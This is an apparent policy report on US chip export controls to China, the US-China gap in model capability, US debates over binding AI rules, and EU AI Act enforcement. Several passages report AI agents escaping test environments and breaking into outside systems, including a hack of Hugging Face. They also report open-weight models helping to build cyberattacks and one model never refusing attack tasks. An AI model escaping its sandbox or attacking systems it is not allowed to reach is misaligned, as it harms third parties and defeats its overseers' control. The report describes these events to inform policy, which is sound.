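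Rented computing power is the largest entry and the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and concludes mainly that the true figure is unknown. The remote-access rule of November 2026 may reduce this amount, but it came too late to affect any of these estimates.

### How much do smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would provide about a third of the computing power physically in China.

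Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. It first counted the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Separately, it estimated how many dealers sell restricted chips in China and how many chips each sells, which gave 700,000.

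Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the listed total: an alleged scheme by employees of the server maker Supermicro, and chips apparently missing from data centres run by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Many of the allegations have not been proven in court. The estimate also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumed this was about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

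Trade records offer a rough check on evasion of the controls. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some buyers make little effort to hide their purchases. Using Chinese government records and other sources, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts.

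Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Quartz reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him. Given the indictments, Kessler is clearly right that diversion happens, so the debate should be about its scale.

### Did the controls cause the shortage?

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Some of that difference would exist without controls, because American companies have more money to spend. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

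China has also restricted its own supply of chips. According to IFP, after the US let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, Chinese regulators banned companies from buying it, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would hardly pay that if they could get enough chips legally, so the controls must be keeping some chips out.

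Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million this year, and its chips are far more powerful on average. In computing power, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total of 23 million H100-equivalents.

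Even that output depends on foreign parts. Chinese companies make little of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower substitute. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

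The controls on memory and chipmaking machines may therefore matter as much as the better-known ban on selling finished chips. Without the most advanced machines, Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's can. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips together, which works but uses more electricity. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site.

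### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI measures the gap by finding the American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one, then counting the months between their releases. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as examiners do for students and exam questions, using this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. The estimates differ largely because the two sides used different tests. On a well-known mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers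 can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private one is probably the better guide.

On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model, a big difference for a gap of eight months. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

In June the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, and the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with American models from December 2025 and February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately tested its hacking ability and found that the gap for open-weight models, previously six to ten months, had narrowed.

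| Chinese model | Tester | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |

Other measures also showed China catching up for most of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily.

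The trend then seems to have reversed. In late November, Ahmed reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. According to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), by the technology site Huxiu, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 18 points on 8 December, compared with 4 points in January, on an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But the firm changed the index between those dates to give more weight to private questions and complex tasks. A safer measure of the recent change is the widening over roughly the last month, which Huxiu puts at 6 points, from 12 to 18.

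### Why the gap does not measure the controls

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows fourfold a year, and at that rate a sevenfold difference equals about 17 months of growth. This is only a rough guide, since no country puts all its chips into one model, but the measured gap between the two countries' models is well under 17 months. Chinese developers have evidently made up much of the difference by means other than computing power.

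Export controls on new purchases take effect gradually because chips bought earlier remain usable until they wear out or become too slow to compete. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies legally bought about 116,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, before Washington tightened the rules in October 2023.

Developers also learned to do more with each chip. They now process many users' requests together and use different machines to read a question and write the answer, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The controls gave them a strong reason to find these savings, although any company with a large computing bill would want them too.

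Chinese labs also used distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect those outputs. American efforts to stop distillation may explain part of the recent widening of the gap, and Ahmed lists both those efforts and export controls among the pressures on Chinese labs.

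There is some direct evidence that the chip shortage has slowed model development. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Both could be true, since Chinese chips might be good enough to train a large model but slower and more troublesome than Nvidia's.

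### What the controls have cost

Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, and it sold none of the chips in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But its data-centre chip revenue was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. IFP points out that Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected to sell at least $1 trillion worth of its two newest generations through 2027 and still fall short of demand. For now, then, Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a chip it can't sell to China, and selling that chip to China could leave an American customer waiting. The lost sales would hurt Nvidia more if the AI boom slowed.

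Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. *Escape Velocity*, a study by the analyst firm Futurum, puts Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips at $340 million in late 2023 and $4.73 billion two years later. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so Huawei would have grown anyway, but the controls removed much of its competition.

China has also retaliated by cutting off exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American manufacturers need. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to resume Nvidia chip sales to get those shipments moving again. Export controls are less dependable when the other side can bargain them away.

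Relations with allies have suffered too, especially over chipmaking machines. *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*, an analysis by Nikkei Asia, found that China's direct imports of American machines fell by more than 34 per cent in 2025, to about $2 billion. China's imports of chipmaking machines from Malaysia more than doubled, so some of the American trade may have moved there. The Netherlands and Japan remained China's main foreign suppliers. American toolmakers can fairly complain that they are losing business to allies' companies, while those allies can object that Washington wants them to give up a large market for a policy it keeps changing.

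### Chinese models in American companies

The chip rules restrict what American companies sell to China, but they don't stop those companies from using Chinese models, and many now do. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the House committees' three examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them helps handle about 80,000 customer-support interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no allegation that the companies had broken the law.

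The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen warn that models will be harder to trace because companies can modify and rename them, and that removing them could take years and cost billions.

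The comparison with telecoms networks is fair about dependence but less so about supply, because a Chinese company could stop servicing a network, whereas a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does. Hidden flaws in a model are a more serious worry, and according to the report, ordinary tests may miss them.

Releasing open weights also helps Chinese developers cope with a chip shortage. Once they have trained a model, American customers can run it on American-owned chips, so the developers don't need their own chips to serve those customers. The committees attribute adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. The cost advantage may be fading, though. Huxiu reports that one OpenAI model now scores 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at about $1 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scores 42 at about $5.

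### The best case on each side

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls the controls "a major contributor" to America's lead and wants Congress to tighten them. He has an interest in the outcome because his company competes with Chinese developers. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who has no obvious stake of that kind, also argues for keeping the controls, on the grounds that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. The production estimates support that view. If Chinese factories can't replace the missing chips this decade, selling Nvidia's chips to China would give away an advantage for little in return.

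Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said they had spurred Chinese rivals and helped to cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 per cent. Nvidia had the most to gain from ending the controls, but his argument deserves an answer, because if Chinese developers build everything around Huawei's chips and software, the United States will eventually be unable to slow them by withholding its own.

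The disagreement is largely about timing, and the next two years should help settle it. McGuire's case will look strong if Huawei's output stalls once it runs out of foreign memory chips. If output keeps growing quickly, Huang will have been right about the incentives, even if he was wrong about smuggling. At present, the evidence supports keeping the controls if the aim is to limit China's computing power.

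### Does a longer lead buy time for safety?

A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to skip tests. In theory, a longer lead would give it more time to run them. But the lead makes AI safer only if the developer uses the extra months for safety, and chip controls don't require it to test anything. It could use the whole lead to build a more dangerous model. Amodei asks for compulsory testing in a separate part of his essay, which suggests that he doesn't expect the controls to make developers test their models.

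Dario Amodei's case for a lead in AI is mainly about power. He compares a country three years behind to an army of swordsmen facing modern marines. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this Cold War logic. The measured lead is months rather than years, so the controls have not yet produced the advantage he describes.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 is the best example of a useful lead over rivals. By September, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was about as good as Mythos at building complete cyberattacks, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China. Defenders therefore had about five months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone could download a comparable tool.

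Those five months were valuable. The committees report that in late September and early October an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten test tasks that asked it to develop attacks, and users can remove the safeguards of any open-weight model. If the chip shortage delayed such models even slightly, it gave defenders everywhere extra time. But nobody has shown how much of that delay the controls caused, and it helped partly because Anthropic restricted Mythos and shared it with defenders.

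A national lead also gives each company less freedom to delay than it seems to. On one CAISI hacking test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 71 per cent of the problems and Anthropic's Mythos 66 per cent. If Anthropic had paused for five months to run more tests, OpenAI could have overtaken it while both stayed ahead of China. A rule that applied to every American developer would deal with this problem without necessarily using up the whole lead. If companies kept training their next models during a mandatory one-month review, an eight-month lead would fall to seven months, and a four-month lead to three.

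## What moves a country from voluntary steps to binding rules, and what holds it back?

American AI companies made their first joint safety promises to the White House in July 2023. By early December 2026, three states had written much of what they promised into law, but Congress had passed nothing that required a developer to test a frontier model. Part of the delay was deliberate, because many people who wanted regulation, including some at the companies, thought lawmakers should first find out which dangers were real. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies' computers and voters have grown more worried. Politicians in Washington still disagree about state laws, about China, and about whether the worst dangers exist.

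### The case for going in stages

If legislators write detailed rules before a danger appears, they may guess wrong, and companies will then spend effort on the wrong precautions. Supporters of staged regulation would therefore first require developers to disclose what they test and what goes wrong. Legislators can then write stricter rules for the dangers that this evidence shows are serious. Amodei links this to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

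Amodei's best evidence comes from Anthropic's own safety framework. He writes that when the company sets requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. (The 95 per cent looks more like a figure of speech than a measurement.) A company can rewrite its own framework fairly easily, but a legislature may need years to amend a law. Amodei gives this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

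In June 2026 Amodei declared the first stage over. "Now the risks are clearly here," he wrote, and he called for binding rules. He pointed mainly to the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model and said biological risks might soon follow. So by his own account, only one of the four dangers he wants developers to test for had clearly arrived, and his plan already goes somewhat beyond the evidence. That seems sensible, since nobody should want to wait for proof that a model can help make a pathogen. But it also shows that "wait until the risk is clear" can, in practice, allow rules for risks that are not yet clear.

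Critics of staging say that it has mostly produced delay. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall that Hickok told a House committee in March 2023 that the country lacked the laws and government expertise it needed. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators, technology executives and other guests. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data later failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because the press and the public learned little about the proposals or why they mattered. Either way, a waiting period can't supply evidence for better laws if the discussions are held in private.

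Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The company plans to back its proposals with substantial money. Commenting on OpenAI's similar plan, the Institute for Security and Technology compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it entered the frontier. How much such requirements protect incumbents depends on the threshold and on who pays. A firm that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit, so a long wait for a tester would hurt it more than the fee.

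Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money explains talk of a slowdown better than safety does, and they ask why the government doesn't use the laws it has. Whatever the companies' motives, those laws give no federal agency a general power to test a frontier model before it causes harm, though they can punish some harms afterward.

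### How drug law grew stricter

Amodei compares AI to drugs, among other products, and American drug law did develop in stages.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was largely a labelling law. Manufacturers had to say on the label if a medicine contained certain substances, including alcohol, morphine and cocaine, and they could not lie about the ingredients, but they did not have to test anything. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act did not forbid a false claim that a medicine cured cancer, and Congress only partly closed that gap the following year.

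Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933, but it stalled in Congress for most of the next five years. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The company had checked the flavour but not the toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested poison as medicine was not itself illegal, so officials could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

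The new law, which Congress passed in June 1938, required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, the company could usually go ahead. OpenAI now proposes a similar deadline for CAISI.

That deadline nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass a drug bill that came out of hearings on high prices. After the thalidomide story broke in the United States, Congress passed a version of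 his bill in October 1962. It required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

The 1962 US drug law did not quite fit the scandal that produced it. Thalidomide was unsafe, but the law's most famous new requirement was that drugs be shown to work, because that was in the bill that happened to be ready.

This history supports the order of the stages, since disclosure came first, then a safety check, then a higher standard of proof. It also suggests that legislators in a crisis tend to pass whatever bill is already written, which is a good reason to draft AI bills carefully before anyone needs them.

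But this history gives much less support to the reasoning behind staging. Disclosure was supposed to reveal the danger in time for legislators to act, but deaths, rather than the labels of 1906, revealed the danger of the elixir. The first two steps were also 32 years apart, and the third came 24 years later, while an AI model may stay at the frontier for a few months.

Drugs are also easier to recall. In 1937 inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons of elixir the company had made, but nobody could recover the copies of an open-weight model after its release. A pathogen designed with a model's help could also spread to people who had never used AI, while a bad drug harms the people who take it.

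Rules do not always get stricter. In 1994 Congress let companies sell most dietary supplements without first proving that they were safe or effective. Requiring approval can also reduce the number of new products. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half after 1962, though other researchers have attributed part of the fall to other causes.

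### What has pushed AI policy forward

Bills have done best when they required what the big companies already did. CSIS found the same four duties in all nine frameworks it compared: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. Anthropic published its own version while states were debating their bills and recommended it to legislators. Requiring existing practice makes laws easier to pass, since the largest developers have little to lose, but a legislature that copies company practice will rarely require anything new. Illinois's compulsory audit is the main exception so far.

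Incidents can revive ideas that legislators dropped. The release of Mythos in April 2026 demonstrated an alarming ability, though it harmed nobody. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then spoke of an order that would let companies release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump signed in June was voluntary, so Mythos moved the administration only part of the way towards binding rules.

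Over the summer, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Solender, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

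In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also warned publicly about their companies' products. Solender reports that all this revived interest in older bills, including one by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran requiring AI systems to have a human-operated "kill switch". CSIS had earlier concluded that the kill switch idea had lost support.

The incidents led to letters and bills but no federal statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election. The elixir had killed more than 100 people before Congress acted in 1938. None of the reported AI break-ins killed anyone, which may have made it easier for Congress to wait.

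Companies have pushed for federal law for their own reasons. OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt rules that states have tried out and then override the state versions. A developer that faces different reporting deadlines in different states would prefer a single deadline, so each new state law gives companies another reason to accept a binding federal one. That incentive would disappear if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them.

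Public opinion is the newest pressure. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 52 per cent in June 2026. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Among people aged 18 to 34, the concerned share rose from 40 to 55 per cent in two years. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

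The exit poll is weaker evidence than it looks because its question combined AI with data centres. Voters backed restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures, and many of them were probably thinking about electricity bills. In June, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) had already attributed a series of new AI bills to voters' worries about their communities. Amodei thinks data centres have become an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by protecting jobs and lowering power bills, without requiring tests for dangerous capabilities.

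### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption, in which national law displaces state law, has caused more trouble than any detail of testing. In 2025 Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but Congress dropped it from that summer's budget law. They tried again in the autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

President Trump then acted without Congress. According to CSIS, his December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and set out ways to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the federal government has to win in court or persuade the state to back down. The order may have discouraged some legislatures, but it did not stop Illinois, whose House passed the strictest of the three frontier laws with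 no votes against. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws with a light national framework.

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 offered a compromise. It would preempt state laws for three years, and only those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, not those on their use or deployment. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), California would lose a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft did not clearly distinguish from "preempted". State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

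The line between development and deployment can be hard to draw. A state might require a developer to test a model for hacking ability before release. The developer would say the rule governs development, the state would say it governs deployment, and a court might take years to decide. The Institute for Security and Technology expects similar disputes over OpenAI's proposal, which would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

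Safety groups attacked the draft at once. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a national maximum. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, aimed at Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two main authors. The three frontier laws are very similar, so complying with all of them is less of a burden than talk of a patchwork suggests, though supporters of a single rule have a fair point about duplicated paperwork.

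A more practical objection is that Congress can cancel a state law on the day a bill takes effect, but federal testers need time to hire staff, develop methods and agree on definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a gap between the end of the state law and the start of a working federal system. It cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

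Illinois's audits start in January 2028, but if a FRONTIER Act passed in January 2027, federal assessors might not start work until the second half of 2028 at the earliest. If the act also preempted state rules immediately for three years, as in the June draft, the country could go about six months or more without any compulsory outside audit. Preemption would then expire in January 2030, after the federal assessors had worked for eighteen months at most. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was running.

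The gap would be smaller for disclosure. The institute considers transparency the part of OpenAI's plan closest to ready, because Congress could start from the reports companies already publish.

### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Trump and Johnson both oppose strict rules, citing competition. Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump went further in a social media post that Solender quotes, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and saying that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

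The argument assumes that safety rules would slow American developers, that Chinese developers would not face similar delays, and that the lost time would matter. All three assumptions are plausible for some rules. But Trump's own example of a burden was that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Repealing every AI safety law would not make construction permits easier to obtain. China also has binding AI rules, so American companies would not be the only ones with rules to follow.

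Some rules would slow American developers much more than others. Publishing a safety framework takes almost no time. A one-month review before release need shorten the American lead by only about a month. A long pause in training, or a ban on using AI to improve AI, could erase the lead if China did not join in. The argument that regulation would let China catch up is therefore weak against disclosure, arguable against testing and strong against a ban that applies only in America.

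Supporters of regulation have two main replies. The first is international coordination. Besides tighter chip controls, Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their safety standards so that their companies face compatible rules. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Maryland senator has pressed the White House to negotiate tougher guardrails with China. The second reply, from CSIS, is that national legislation could make foreign customers trust American AI more. That is possible, although after the June export order many of those customers may worry more about losing access than about safety.

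### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026 and will take control in January. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado estimated in a letter to the two candidates for majority leader that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He named AI safety as one of three priorities for the new majority and suggested a special Senate committee on AI.

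Van Hollen is challenging Schumer for the leadership, and AI has become an issue in the contest. He wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, legal liability for the risks they create, and a joint congressional committee. "The Senate moves like a glacier," he said. Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation and said work on it had been under way for months. Giella reports a count showing that, on 23 November, 16 senators backed Schumer and six backed Van Hollen, while most had not taken a clear public position.

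Under either leader, 56 Senate Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass most bills, which require 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes, and so at least eleven Republicans, as well as two-thirds of the House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) concludes that the threat of a veto favours light regulation.

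The obvious bargain, which would give Republicans preemption and Democrats compulsory testing, has already proved difficult. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the June draft the best chance yet of significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) found Democrats split between compromise and sweeping regulation, with a leading House Democrat undercutting the draft. Now that Democrats have won, they may feel less need to compromise, even though they still can't pass much without Republican votes.

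Some want to go well beyond testing. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since named a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a narrower goal for the next Congress.

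That narrower ban has support closer to the leadership. Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider one, and Van Hollen would prohibit self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. Lawmakers would have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from ordinary work, which is hard when AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. Van Hollen's wording at least ties the ban to a danger, but a court would still need a way to tell whether a particular system could evade control.

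All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. In early December only the export-control bills attached to the annual defence bill were close to passing.

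## How do the European Union and China combine testing and export rules?

The European Union and China already require AI testing, while the US Congress has not yet required anyone to test a frontier model. EU law requires developers to check their models for large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Chinese law requires companies to test what a chatbot says, largely about politics and society, before they offer it to the public. China is also drafting export controls on its AI, whereas the EU requires testing without using export controls.

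### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it considers the model just as risky. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

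*Article 55* of the Act gives providers of these models four main duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it.
- Report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
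- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

The developer is responsible for the testing. Under Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, developers should evaluate models "in particular" before first placing them on the market, using either internal or outside testers. Europe therefore has compulsory testing before release, but developers don't need permission to release a model. Open-weight developers, whom the White House's voluntary framework leaves out, have the same four duties if their models pose systemic risk.

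### A voluntary code on top of a binding law

"State of the art" is a vague term, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

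The safety chapter turns the Act's general duties into fairly specific ones. A signatory must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The voluntary code goes further than the law here, since the Act doesn't require outside evaluation.

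The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A serious breach must be reported even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, would therefore probably have been reportable, if the Act applies to tests.

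Most of this paperwork goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary. California, by contrast, makes developers publish their frameworks but gives its officials no routine right to read the unredacted versions.

The code borrows heavily from frameworks that companies had already written, so Europe, like American states, built on voluntary practice. But Europe wrote the binding duties first and filled in the details later, whereas American states waited to see what companies would do and then required some of it.

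### From a request to a recall

The AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can work through several steps, and may skip some:

1. **Questions.** Officials can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company or formally demand information.
2. **Evaluation.** The Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.
3. **Measures.** Under *Article 93*, it can tell the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
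4. **Fine.** The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer before imposing a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation would work. Officials can ask for as much access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure as the company's employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the officials are doing. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that could watch the tests could prepare its next model for them.

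When appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Many qualified testers have worked with these providers, so a strict reading of this rule could leave the Commission with few experts to choose from.

The regulation also gives the Commission an emergency power to keep a model off the market before opening any proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. The effect on the company could be much like that of the American order against Anthropic in June. But the Commission would have to identify an apparent breach of a published law, and the company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, whereas American export orders have an exemption from judicial review.

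The EU has more legal power over AI models than it has capacity to use. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, about 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The number of safety staff is close to the 43 technical employees that CAISI's recent budget could pay for. The EU plans to build capacity to evaluate models, especially their hacking ability, but doesn't expect it to be operational until 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. The Commission can require access to models, which CAISI cannot, but it has less experience and is still assembling the staff to use that access.

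### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 1 August, the day before its new powers began, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent formal requests to selected developers by early September. The Commission did not name the recipients.

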